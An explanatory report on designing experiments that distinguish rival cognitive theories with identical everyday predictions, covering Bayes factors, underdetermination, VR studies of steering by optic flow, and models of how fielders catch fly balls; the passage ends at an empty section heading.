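# Experiments that tell apart theories of cognition which predict the same everyday behaviour

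## Why different theories can predict the same behaviour

Two theories can describe different mental processes and still predict the same behaviour. A baseball fielder who catches a high ball may have predicted where it would land and run there, or may have run in a way that kept the ball's apparent motion steady. Both methods bring the fielder to the same place, so observing more ordinary catches would not show which one fielders use. Similar problems arise in explaining how people find their way through a building and how they decide that one event caused another. To tell such theories apart, researchers create situations in which the theories predict different behaviour, including some situations that are physically impossible.

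The theories in this report are computational, which means that each specifies what information a person uses and what the person computes from it, exactly enough for someone else to derive the person's behaviour in advance. "Fielders rely on experience" is not exact enough to qualify. Ordinary conditions are the situations people normally meet, in which the rival theories predict the same behaviour. An altered condition is a situation created by an experimenter that does not normally occur, and in which the rivals predict different behaviour.

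Mimicry occurs when one theory reproduces the predictions of another that describes a different mechanism. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, suspect that mimicry often keeps theoretical disputes in psychology from being resolved, since researchers can adapt many different theories to fit existing data. They propose testing a theory outside the domain it was designed to explain. They intend this to be done with brain scans, but changing the experimental conditions serves the same purpose using behaviour alone.

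### A shop with only one arrangement

In a hypothetical shop, every product comes in two versions, placed side by side with the cheaper one on the left. One customer's rule is to take the cheaper item, and another's is to take the item on the left. Each makes a mistake one time in ten. An observer watches one of them and wants to know which rule that customer follows.

The observer can compare the theories using a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one theory than under the other. The customer has a 0.9 probability of taking the left-hand item under both the price theory and the position theory, so the ratio for that choice is 0.9/0.9, or 1. When the customer slips and takes the right-hand item, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, which is also 1. For independent choices the ratios multiply, so after a thousand purchases, 900 from the left and 100 from the right, the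 Bayes factor is still exactly 1. The observer can estimate accurately how often the customer slips, but still can't tell which rule the customer follows.

Now the observer swaps the two items on a few shelves, so that the cheaper one stands on the right. The price theory gives the right-hand item a probability of 0.9 and the position theory gives it 0.1. Suppose that the customer takes the cheaper item every time:

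| Choices after the swap | Probability under the price theory | Probability under the position theory | Bayes factor for price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 729 |
| 5 | 0.59049 | 0.00001 | 59,049 |

An observer who began with even odds would be 90% sure of the price theory after one choice of the cheaper item and about 99.9% sure after three. Each choice of the cheaper item multiplies the factor by 9 and each choice of the left-hand item divides it by 9, so a slip cancels one choice of the cheaper item. Four cheaper choices and one slip therefore give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If the customer had kept taking the left-hand item, the same calculation would have favoured the position theory.

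The figure of 59,049 depends on assumptions that belong to neither theory. One is the error rate. If customers err 30% of the time, five cheap choices give a factor of about 69, and if they err half the time, the factor stays at 1 however many choices they make. Another is that the choices are independent, which is false if the customer decides once and then repeats the decision out of habit. Assumptions like these, which are not part of a theory but are needed to derive a prediction from it, are called auxiliary assumptions.

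A Bayes factor also compares only the theories that researchers include. Suppose one manufacturer makes all the cheap versions. When products swap places on the shelf, a customer loyal to that manufacturer follows its products to their new positions, just as a thrifty customer does. The swap almost rules out the theory that customers choose by position, but the Bayes factor between price and loyalty is still 1. Separating those two theories takes a different change, such as raising the favoured manufacturer's prices above its competitor's.

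Theories with adjustable probabilities raise a further difficulty. A theory might say that a customer who meets a rearranged shelf follows the product to its new place with some fixed probability, but leave that probability open. After five choices of the cheap product, its proposer can set the probability to 90% and match the price theory perfectly. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) explains that Bayesian comparison automatically penalises this freedom, because it scores a theory on all the settings it allowed beforehand rather than on the best one found afterwards. If every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely in advance, the adjustable theory gave the five choices an average probability of 1/6. The price theory gave them 0.59, so it leads by a factor of about 3.5. This modest lead shows how much harder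 it is to rule out a flexible rival than a definite one.

Rival theories are seldom this transparent in a real laboratory. Valentin and colleagues point out that researchers ran many experiments before noticing that some models of cognition were indistinguishable under certain conditions. They would rather have a computer search for conditions under which the models' predictions differ before anyone recruits participants.

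### Agreement so far and agreement for good

Price and manufacturer loyalty both explain everything the observer has seen, but they would lead to different predictions if prices changed. Some theories make the same predictions about everything anyone could ever observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a classic case from physics. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation made inside the universe can show which is true.

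Philosophers disagree about how often two theories are permanently indistinguishable by observation. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that any such finding is provisional, because scientists develop new instruments and revise the auxiliary assumptions from which they derive predictions. The usual reply is that a theory may always have some rival that observation can't yet distinguish from it, even if the rival changes over time. For theories of cognition, Laudan and Leplin seem to have the stronger position, at least as practical advice. For example, whether an experimenter can distinguish two theories of how people catch a ball depends a good deal on the ways the ball can be manipulated.

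But suppose one customer in the shop compares the two price tags and takes the cheaper item, while another subtracts each price from the money in hand and takes the item that leaves more change. If neither makes a mistake, they will choose the same item however the shelves or prices are rearranged.

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a cash register as an example. The first level is what the device computes and why. A register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what customers think is fair: buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets these constraints, and they hold whether the register works in decimal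 or binary. The second level is how the device does the computation, which involves a way of writing the numbers and a procedure for combining them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure as a register full of transistors.

Marr used the name "computational theory" only for the top level. Theories of how people catch balls or find their way usually also cover the second level, because they specify which information a person picks up and what steps follow. The two thrifty customers compute the same thing in different ways.

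Mistakes can reveal that difference even when choices do not. Marr observed that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. If the customers are hurried, or the prices make the subtraction awkward, the one who works out the change should make mistakes more often. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used this kind of evidence to assess two procedures they had proposed for how the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Both served the same top-level theory, but measurements of human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first. So whether two theories agree on "all possible behaviour" depends on whether behaviour means only the final choice or also the errors and the time taken.

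The psychologist John Anderson argued that even timing may not be enough. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, was addressing a quarrel over what the mind holds when a person pictures something: an array resembling a picture, or a set of abstract statements about the object. His proof starts from a translation, f, that pairs each possible picture with exactly one set of statements. Take any step T that the picture model performs. The statement model can copy it by translating its statements into a picture, performing T, and translating the result back:

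T* = f · T · f⁻¹ (read from right to left)

The copy passes step by step through states that correspond to the original's and gives the same answers. It also takes the same time if it can perform the three operations as fast as the original performs one.

One theory can match another's predictions more simply than the formula suggests. In one well-known task, people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model turns a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright. A statement model can list the letter's lines and angles and change one number, the angle of tilt, in equally small steps. Anderson considered the small steps no more arbitrary in the statement model than in the picture model. He concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, behaviour could not establish which kind of representation people have.

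Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, answered that the theorem does not support this conclusion. One of the fallacies he listed was the premise that an invertible translation connects the corresponding states of rival theories. Anderson himself also acknowledged a limit. The mimicry works because the proof lets the statement model use any process it needs. Once a theorist has fixed both the representation and the process, the pair makes definite predictions, and an experiment can refute it along with every exact equivalent. Anderson's result is therefore a far greater problem for broad contests, such as pictures against statements, than for a test between two fully specified models. Some broad contests have been very hard to settle. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial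 models, which handle items one at a time, and parallel models, which handle them all together, "shockingly hard to tell apart", and for some experiments there are proofs that the two agree on all the data.

### Crucial experiments and what they leave open

Testing rival theories in a situation where their predictions differ is an old idea. Its best-known modern advocate is the biophysicist John Platt. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their practitioners routinely devise several alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. He wanted scientists to ask of any experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" Observing the thousand purchases in the unaltered shop disproves none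 of the rival hypotheses.

Platt traced the idea to Francis Bacon, one of whose proposals works by altering a condition. Some people held that a body's weight belongs to its own nature, others that it comes from the earth's attraction and weakens with distance. Both views predict the same thing at ground level. In Platt's account, Bacon proposed to set a pendulum clock beside a spring-driven one and carry both up a tall steeple. If the pendulum clock then ran slower, the earth's attraction was the cause of weight. The logic is sound, but the effect is small, since a pendulum clock a hundred metres up loses between one and two seconds a day. An altered condition has to make the predictions differ by more than the noise in the measurements.

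Platt wrote that a calculation matching an experiment to five decimal places rules out a great many alternative hypotheses, whereas a match to only one or two places may be no better than a rule of thumb would give. But he noted that Bohr's and Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict exactly the same Rydberg constant, the number that fixes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, so measuring it more precisely could not tell them apart. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that Platt's article has been severely criticised for its history, its philosophy and its idealised picture of the sciences it presents as models.

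The deepest objection came before Platt, from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued early in the twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many auxiliary assumptions, including some about the instruments and the circumstances, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Duhem's example was an experiment by Léon Foucault that seemed to decide between two theories of light. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it is a stream of particles, and slower if it is a wave. Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem replied that the result condemned the particle theorists' whole system without showing which part was wrong, and that physicists could have rebuilt the system around particles if they had wanted to. He added that light might be neither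 particles nor waves, so refuting one theory does not prove the other. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction can be right or wrong, as two cases from astronomy show. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers again postulated an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the prediction failed because Newton's theory was wrong.

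Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be the theory, a the auxiliary assumption and d the failed prediction, and suppose that d counts against the theory only by showing that h and a are not both true. Then

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

where P(h) is the probability of the theory before the result and P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the theory is true.

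If the customer in the shop keeps reaching to the left after the swap, too often for slips to explain, the price theory could still be true, because its prediction also assumed that the customer read the tags. A thrifty person who had learnt over the years that the bargain stands on the left might well have stopped reading them. If the theory and the assumption each had a 50% chance beforehand, the theory's probability drops to 33%. If the observer had checked that the customer saw both prices, and so put the assumption at 95%, the theory's probability drops from 50% to about 5%. A theory that began at 90%, combined with a 50% assumption, drops only to 82%. These sums fit Laudan's answer to Quine that, although one can always save a theory by blaming something else, doing so is not always equally reasonable. Experimenters can make a failed prediction stronger evidence against a theory by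 testing its auxiliary assumptions separately.

Every experiment that alters familiar conditions relies on the auxiliary assumption that people handle the new situation by the same process they use in the familiar one. A customer who notices the rearranged shelves, for example, may start to think about prices for the first time. Looking only at the first few choices after the swap reduces this problem, but old habits are strongest then and may influence those choices.

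Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different things, which causes some confusion. It can mean a situation unlike the ordinary world, such as a shelf with the bargain on the wrong side or a ball that flies as no real ball could. It can also mean a person's thought about what would have happened: "had I taken the other one, I would have saved money." A customer can shop at the rearranged shelf without having such thoughts, and can have them in a normal shop. Calling the first an "altered condition" allows "counterfactual" to be kept for the second. The second meaning matters most in experiments on how people judge causes.

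An experimenter can easily swap two items on a shelf, but can't make a real ball hang in the air or a real corridor lead somewhere impossible. Virtual reality (VR) uses a display, usually worn on the head, that redraws the scene as the participant moves. This lets the experimenter control how the world responds to the participant's actions.

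## Walking to a target in a displaced virtual world

One of the simplest uses of VR has been to study how people walk to a visible target. There are two main theories of how people steer. According to the visual direction theory, a person sees where the target lies relative to their body and walks that way. According to the optic flow theory, the person uses the pattern of visual motion that walking produces, called optic flow, and turns until the pattern shows that they are moving towards the target.

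The American psychologist James Gibson discovered this pattern during the Second World War, while he was leading research on pilot testing and training for the US Army Air Force. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, recounts that Gibson and his colleagues put a camera in the nose of an aeroplane, filmed glide landings and traced how each part of the image moved. Everything streamed outwards from one motionless point, the focus of expansion, which lay in the direction the plane was travelling (its heading). Any other point moves across the view at a speed given by

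angular speed = V × sin β / d

where V is the observer's speed, d is the distance to the point and β is the angle between the point and the heading. For someone walking at 1.2 metres per second, a lamp post four metres away and 30° to one side moves at 0.15 radians, or about 9°, per second. An object exactly on the heading does not move at all, because the sine of zero is zero. If the optic flow theory is right, walkers turn until this motionless point is on the target.

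In ordinary conditions the two theories predict the same walk. The focus of expansion lies in the direction a person is walking, so anyone who walks straight towards a door also puts the focus on the door. If they veer 5° to the left, the door is 5° to the right of both their walking direction and the focus, and under either theory they turn back by 5°. Walkers on dry land rarely get carried off the course they aim for, but swimmers can. Rogers (2021) points out in *Optic Flow* that a swimmer crossing a river may aim their body at a spot on the far bank while the current carries them downstream, and that the focus of expansion lies in the direction they are actually moving.

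### A displacement of ten degrees

In *Optic flow is used to control human walking*, Warren, Kay, Zosh and colleagues (2001) had participants wear a headset and walk through a virtual scene in which the focus of expansion lay 10° to the left or right of the direction they were actually walking. A program can do this by measuring each head movement and shifting the viewpoint by the same distance in a direction 10° off. If the shift is 10° to the right and the participant moves ten centimetres forwards, the view changes as though they had moved 9.8 centimetres forwards and 1.7 centimetres to the right.

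Suppose the displacement is to the right and the target is ten metres away. A person who steers by visual direction always points their feet at the target, so they always move through the scene 10° to the right of it. This angle between heading and target is the heading error, and here it stays at 10° all the way. The sideways part of each step makes the target slip to the left, the person turns left to follow it, and their path becomes a curve that tightens near the target:

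r = r₀ × e^(−θ / tan 10°)

Here r is the distance still to go, r₀ is the starting distance and θ is the angle by which the target's direction has shifted since the start. The path is furthest from the straight line when the person has 3.7 metres to go. The gap there is about 65 centimetres, far more than the few centimetres people sway as they walk. The person still reaches the target, and the curve is only about 15 centimetres longer than the straight line, so only the shape of the path shows how they steered.

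A person who steers by optic flow sees the focus of expansion 10° to the right of the target and turns left until the two coincide. Their feet now point 10° to the left of the target, but the displacement carries them to it. There is no flow to use until the person starts moving, so the path is only nearly straight. Their heading error starts at 10° and falls to zero.

In *People on the go follow the flow*, Bower describes an experiment with ten volunteers. With a single target in the dark, they walked the curve that the visual direction theory predicts. As the researchers added textured surfaces, the paths became straighter, and they were straightest in a scene with a forest of poles, where near poles slid past far ones. In bare scenes, according to Bower, each volunteer walked a few feet, stopped, turned towards the target and set off again. In scenes with plenty of texture, they corrected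 their heading continuously and often walked slightly sideways, as the optic flow theory predicts for someone who keeps facing the target.

Warren and colleagues concluded that people use both kinds of information, and that flow dominates as the scene provides more of it. One simple way to write such a combination is to let d be the angle from the walking direction to the target, f the angle from the focus of expansion to the target, and w the weight a person gives to flow, between 0 and 1. The person turns until

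(1 − w) × d + w × f = 0

The displacement keeps d and f 10° apart, so the person settles at a heading error of (1 − w) × 10°. If w is 0, the error is 10° and the path has the full 65-centimetre bulge. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the error is 5° and the bulge is about 32 centimetres. If w is 0.8, the error is 2° and the bulge is about 13 centimetres.

Because the weight is adjustable, matching any single path is only weak evidence for the model. But if the weight rises with the amount of flow, adding texture should make the paths straighter, and the results agreed with that. Combining the two cues is also useful in practice. A person who could steer only by flow would have trouble reaching a distant light at night, which gives a direction to aim for but almost no flow.

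### The conflict with prism glasses

An earlier experiment had led to a different conclusion. A prism in front of the eye shifts the whole view sideways, moving the target and the focus of expansion together. Someone who steers by visual direction should therefore set off to one side of the real target and follow a curve like the one in the displaced virtual scene, while someone who steers by flow should walk almost straight. In *Guidance of locomotion on foot uses perceived target location* (1998), Rushton, Harris and colleagues found that people wearing prisms walked along the curve, and concluded that walkers use the target's perceived location rather than optic flow.

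This is hard to explain with the combined model, because real surroundings normally provide plenty of flow, so people wearing prisms should have walked fairly straight. The prisms may narrow the view and hide much of the ground just ahead, where flow is fastest because the ground is close. Greville-Harris and Carre (2001), in *Is optic flow used to guide walking while wearing a displacing prism?*, reproduced the curved paths, then tried to rule out this explanation and found that performance did not improve. Harris and Bonas, in *Optic flow and scene structure do not always contribute to the control*, examined the suggestion that richer surroundings would change the path. As their title indicates, flow and the layout of the scene did not always contribute. Rogers cites four sets of experimental data that favour visual direction.

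Something other than flow might also explain the straighter paths in VR. Pochopien and Fahle (2015), in *How to Get the Full Prism Effect*, asked 44 people to point while wearing prisms, and even the first pointing error was much smaller than the optical shift. They suggest that people who know the structure of a room may perceive less of the displacement. In the dark, with the body turned slightly in the direction of the shift, the error matched the full power of the prism. Adding texture to a virtual scene adds visible structure as well as motion, so a person who steered purely by visual direction might also walk straighter there, which would mimic the effect of using flow. But people walking with prisms in real surroundings could see plenty of structure too, and should have straightened their paths for the same reason.

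Steering by flow alone can't explain the curved paths in the dark or with prisms, and steering by visual direction alone has difficulty with the textured virtual scenes. Warren acknowledges that later experiments supported both theories, but reports that recent work has confirmed that how much people rely on each cue depends on how much flow is available. Rogers largely agrees. A weighted combination of the two cues is the best supported of the three accounts, although nobody has fully explained why it works so much better in VR than with prisms.

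Researchers have also questioned which property of the flow straightens the path. *Retinal optic flow during natural locomotion* measured people walking over natural terrain and found that the flow relative to the head changes so much within each step that it is probably a poor guide for steering to a distant goal. The image on the retina is steadier because the eyes stay fixed on one point in the scene. When that point lies off the walker's path, the image rotates around it, and this rotation (retinal curl) shows on which side the walker will pass the point. Displacing the scene by 10° also adds curl. A walker who turned to cancel the curl, perhaps only to place their feet and keep their balance, would walk straighter in textured scenes without locating the focus of expansion. The 2001 experiment separated flow from visual direction, but it did not show whether walkers used the flow to cancel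 curl or to locate the focus of expansion.

In *Retinal curl as a functional signal for heading estimation*, Zorpala and López-Moliner (2026) altered the curl directly. Their participants stayed still and watched a simulated walk on a large screen while looking at a point on the ground, in some trials two or four metres to the side of the path. They turned a dial to show where they thought they were heading. With natural curl, they judged their heading to be further from the point they were looking at than it really was. The bias disappeared when the researchers cancelled the curl and reversed when they overcorrected it. This is strong evidence that curl affects where people think they are heading, but it is less certain that curl affects where they walk, because the participants weren't walking.

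A person could also steer by watching only whether the target slides sideways, which researchers call target drift. Warren argued that the curved paths in the dark rule this out, because someone who cancelled the drift would walk straight. But *Use of target drift in heading judgments* (Li, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the walker turns after each step in proportion to the drift. A turn equal to the drift produces the same kind of spiral that visual direction predicts, and larger turns bring the path closer to a straight line. So the curved paths count against strong correction for drift, but weak correction could have produced them.

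Li and colleagues, who include the lead author of the prism study, also showed that drift is a good source of information about heading. People watching a simulated approach judged their heading at least as precisely from a lone drifting target as from a field of moving objects in which the target appeared only at the end. But when the heading was more than 6° from the target, they were less accurate with drift alone, with an average error of 4.4° compared with 2.6° with the field. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to ask which cue dominates, because the usefulness of each depends on the surroundings and the task. For example, drift reveals little about heading when the target is far away.

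### How a VR laboratory works

With VR, Warren and colleagues could hold the displacement at 10° while varying how much flow the scene provided, which is difficult to do with prisms in a real place. Warren and Andrew Duchon similarly controlled flow in a virtual hallway, where people walked on a treadmill while the pattern on one wall moved faster or slower than it should. The walkers shifted to where the flow on the two sides was equal, as honeybees do when flying down a striped corridor.

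*Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) describes VR as a continuous cycle of tracking, rendering and display. Sensors measure where the head is and which way it faces, a computer draws the view from that position for each eye, and the headset shows the two images. Early systems used mechanical or magnetic sensors, but most headsets now use built-in cameras that film the room. According to Brown University (2007), participants in Warren's laboratory walk in a darkened room.

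Any delay in the cycle means that participants see the view from a moment ago. If someone turns their head at 100° per second and the image arrives 50 milliseconds late, the scene is 5° out of place, half the displacement that Warren and colleagues introduced on purpose. The same delay puts the viewpoint only six centimetres behind a person walking at 1.2 metres per second. Delay is therefore a bigger problem when people look around quickly than when they walk steadily towards a target.

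Headsets also tend to show less of the scene at once than people normally see. Dunn and Rushton (2018), in *Lateral visual occlusion does not change walking trajectories*, restricted vision on one side while healthy young people walked to a target in a real room and in virtual scenes, and found no significant change in their paths in either setting. This is reassuring about ordinary walking in VR, but less so about the comparison between theories, because they did not displace the scene. Visual direction and flow still agreed, so a person who lost some of one could have relied on the other.

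### Which distortions affect the comparison

Bailenson and colleagues report that people in VR can greatly underestimate distances, and that the error grows with distance. Possible causes include the narrow view, the weight of the headset and imperfect depth cues. The eyes also have to focus on the display while turning inwards as if the object were at its virtual distance, which does not happen in ordinary vision. Little of this matters for the walking experiment, because both theories are about angles, and a target that looks seven metres away instead of ten still lies in the same direction. The error would matter much more for a theory in which people calculate an object's distance.

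People also misjudge speed in virtual environments, which matters more for the optic flow theory than for the other. *The perception of walking speed in a virtual environment* (Banton, Stefanucci and colleagues, 2005) found that geometrically correct flow looked too slow to people walking on a treadmill in a headset, although the effect disappeared when they looked down or to the side, or walked slowly. *The Calibration Of Optic Flow Produced By Walking* (2002) described an earlier experiment in which the flow had to be about 50% faster to seem normal. Slowing every part of the flow equally doesn't move the focus of expansion, so the optic flow theory still predicts the same path. But people who find the flow unconvincing may give it less weight. A narrow view that cuts off the ground near the feet would have the same effect. Both problems would lead an experiment to understate the role of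 flow, so they can't explain why flow seemed to matter in the textured scenes.

Some distortions are present in every condition but larger in some than in others. Ida, Fukuhara and Ogata (2022), in *Virtual reality modulates the control of upper limb motion*, asked 13 men to catch balls with one hand in a real room and in a virtual one projected onto three walls and the floor. In both rooms, the men raised their arms more quickly when the ball was faster. With the fastest balls (about 15 metres per second), raising the arm took longer in VR than in the real room, but with slower balls the difference was not significant. An experimenter could therefore use this set-up to test whether faster balls produce quicker movements, but it may distort measurements of how much quicker they are.

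It is harder to rule out that people change strategy in a virtual world. Clemenson, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Spatial Relationships Between Real and Virtual Experiences*, hid ten objects in a grove of 20 trees on a university campus and built a virtual copy of the grove. Some of their 77 participants learnt the locations in one version and then searched in the other. General knowledge of the locations carried over, but people used it less flexibly in the virtual grove, especially when they began from a new position. The comparison was not quite fair, because participants walked to the new starting point in the real grove but were moved there instantly in the virtual one. They also explored the virtual grove on a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, so the result may not apply to people who walk through a virtual scene.

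In a separate experiment, however, Clemenson and colleagues found that how people experience a virtual environment, including whether they use a headset, can strongly affect their navigation strategy. If VR itself changes the strategy, a correct finding about how people steer in VR may not apply outside it, even if every condition uses the same headset. Comparing the paths people walk in a real room and in an undisplaced virtual copy is only a partial check, because people could use a different strategy in each and still walk the same path.

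VR can also make people feel sick, so some participants may have to stop early. If dropping out is unrelated to how people steer, the experimenter has less data but the comparison is still fair. The comparison becomes unfair if the displaced scenes make more people ill than the normal ones do, or if the people who leave are those who respond most strongly to flow. In the second case, the remaining participants would walk more curved paths than the original group would have, and visual direction would seem more important than it is. Reporting how many participants dropped out of each condition would help readers judge whether this happened.

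## Catching a fly ball on an impossible path

A baseball outfielder has a harder steering problem than someone walking to a door, because nothing marks the place the outfielder needs to reach. A high ball may stay in the air for four seconds and come down in front of the fielder, behind them or well off to one side. Researchers use the term "outfielder problem" for the question of how fielders get to the right place in time.

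Most people would explain the catch by trajectory prediction (TP). The fielder watches the first part of the flight, uses an internal model of how balls fly to work out where the ball will land, and runs there. Brown University recalls Willie Mays's famous catch in the 1954 World Series, when he turned his back on a ball hit deep into centre field, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. He could hardly have done that without some idea of where the ball was going. But the catch is famous because fielders rarely take their eyes off the ball. William Warren, who led the walking experiments in the displaced virtual world, also doubts that people can see what a prediction requires. He says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* that human vision cannot pick up the ball's motion in three dimensions from so far away.

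According to two other theories, a fielder can get to where the ball comes down without knowing in advance where that will be. In optical acceleration cancellation (OAC), the fielder runs so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. In the linear optical trajectory theory (LOT), the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel along a straight line. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, use the outfielder problem as a main example in their argument that perception and movement can replace internal models.

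### Chapman's calculation

OAC goes back to a calculation that the physicist Seville Chapman published in 1968. The elevation angle, α, is how far above the horizontal the fielder has to look to see the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose that the ball starts at eye level, stays in the air for T seconds, moves horizontally at a constant speed v and meets no air resistance. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A fielder standing at the landing point is v(T − t) away from it horizontally. When one is divided by the other, T − t cancels:

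tan α = gt / (2v)

Neither g nor v changes during the flight, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If the fielder looked through an upright pane of glass, the ball's image would climb the glass at a steady speed.

If a ball lands 40 metres from the batter after four seconds, v is 10 metres per second. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still.

| Time | Height of ball | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 5 m too close to the batter | Fielder 5 m too far back |
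|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14.7 m | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 0.98 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| 3 s | 14.7 m | 1.47 | 2.94 | 0.98 |

For the fielder at the landing point, the tangent rises by 0.49 every second. For one who is too close, it rises by 0.59, then 0.72, then 1.64, because the ball is about to pass overhead. For one who is too far back, it rises by 0.42, then 0.36, then 0.20. A fielder can therefore run back if the image is speeding up and forwards if it is slowing down, without needing to know the ball's speed, its distance or how long it will stay up.

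The strategy also works while the fielder is moving. If the fielder runs away from the batter at a constant speed u that brings them to the landing point on time, then tan α = gt / (2(v − u)), which still rises steadily. For the fielder who began 5 metres too far back and jogs forwards at 1.25 metres per second, the tangent rises by 0.44 every second. For the one who began too close and runs back at the same speed, it rises by 0.56. Neither has to know the correct rate beforehand, since keeping the rate constant at any value brings them to the ball.

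McLeod and Dienes showed in 1996 that the strategy still works when air resistance slows the ball and the fielder's running speed varies. They also pointed out that the fielder need not control the tangent exactly. The fielder will reach the ball as long as the angle keeps increasing, but more and more slowly, so that it never reaches 90°. In the example, the angle rises to 26° in the first second, then by another 18° in the next and 11° in the third. Later versions of OAC often use the looser rule.

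### Balls that go to one side

Chapman's rule tells a fielder when to run forwards or back, but most balls also go to the left or right. Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed LOT in 1995 to explain both movements at once. Their theory uses a second angle, β, which is the horizontal angle at the fielder between the place where the ball started and the point on the ground directly beneath it. The fielder runs so that

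tan α / tan β = constant

If tan α is 0.5 when tan β is 0.1, the ratio is 5. To keep that ratio when tan α reaches 1, the fielder must be where tan β is 0.2. The ball's image then follows a straight line. A fielder who sees it curve downwards should run forwards, and one who sees it curve upwards should run back. LOT cannot guide the fielder when the ball comes straight at them, because β stays at zero and there is no ratio to control.

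*The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2006) kept Chapman's rule and added one for sideways movement. The combination is called GOAC. A fielder turns to follow a ball travelling sideways, and the added rule is to run so that the speed of this turning stays constant. The speed is zero if the fielder keeps level with the ball, but a steady turn in either direction also satisfies the rule. If the fielder turns faster and faster, they are running either too slowly or too fast to meet the ball.

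Together, the two rules fix the fielder's path. At any moment α must have a certain value, which places the fielder somewhere on a circle around the point beneath the ball. Three seconds into the example, the ball is 14.7 metres up and the tangent of α should be 1.47, so the circle has a radius of 10 metres. The sideways rule gives a line across the ground, and the fielder heads for the point where the line meets the circle. They never choose a direction or a speed directly. Under GOAC, however, a fielder can adjust one of the two movements without changing the other, but LOT ties them together.

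### Why ordinary catches could not decide

McLeod, Reed and Dienes filmed 165 successful catches by five male cricketers and a female football goalkeeper. They fired tennis balls from almost 15 metres above the ground, and the balls took less than two seconds to come down. They then simulated how two fielders would have run for the same balls, one using GOAC and the other LOT. Each simulated fielder copied the real one for the first 0.6 seconds and then used its own strategy. On average, the GOAC fielder was 19.0 centimetres from the real one and the LOT fielder 22.4 centimetres. The 3.4-centimetre difference was statistically reliable but much smaller than the average error of 15.9 centimetres in locating the real fielders on the film.

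McLeod and colleagues explain that some of LOT's success is a by-product of geometry. When a fielder approaches the ball's path from the side, as GOAC often requires, α and β increase together and their ratio stays roughly constant, whether or not the fielder intends it. In *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001) found that people started running left or right about 220 milliseconds before they started running forwards or back, which would be enough to bend their path. LOT's supporters had cited the slight curve in most running paths as evidence for their theory, which predicts it.

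The same catches contained better evidence against LOT. Under LOT, before the fielder set off, the curve of the ball's image should have indicated whether to run forwards or back. McLeod and colleagues found that it indicated the direction the fielder took in only 51 of 88 catches, not reliably better than chance. Whether tan α was speeding up or slowing down indicated the right direction in 81 of 88. In *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* (2002), the same three researchers made a similar criticism of data published by LOT's supporters. In those data, balls that were going to land behind the fielder gave the cue that, under LOT, should have sent the fielder forwards.

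This evidence doesn't distinguish OAC from TP. A fielder who predicted every landing point perfectly would have set off in the right direction all 88 times. The acceleration of the image is a good sign of where a ball will land, so it will match the fielder's choice whether or not the fielder uses it.

The fielders were still moving when they took the catch, although people who know where a ball will land might be expected to run there and wait. In an easier task, five cricketers each made 40 catches from four starting positions, with the machine throwing the ball the same way every time. Their average speed just before the catch was 1.45 metres per second over the first 12 catches and 1.62 over the last 12, so they had not learnt to get there early. This is decent evidence that fielders don't sprint to the landing spot and wait, but weak evidence against prediction in general, because someone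 who knows both where and when the ball will land can choose a running speed that gets them there just as it does.

A more basic obstacle was that anyone who catches a ball will see roughly the pattern that OAC describes, however they managed the catch. To find out whether fielders respond to that pattern, an experimenter has to change it during the flight. But a real ball's path is settled once it is in the air, so only the fielder's own running can change how the elevation angle develops.

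### A ball that falls in a straight line

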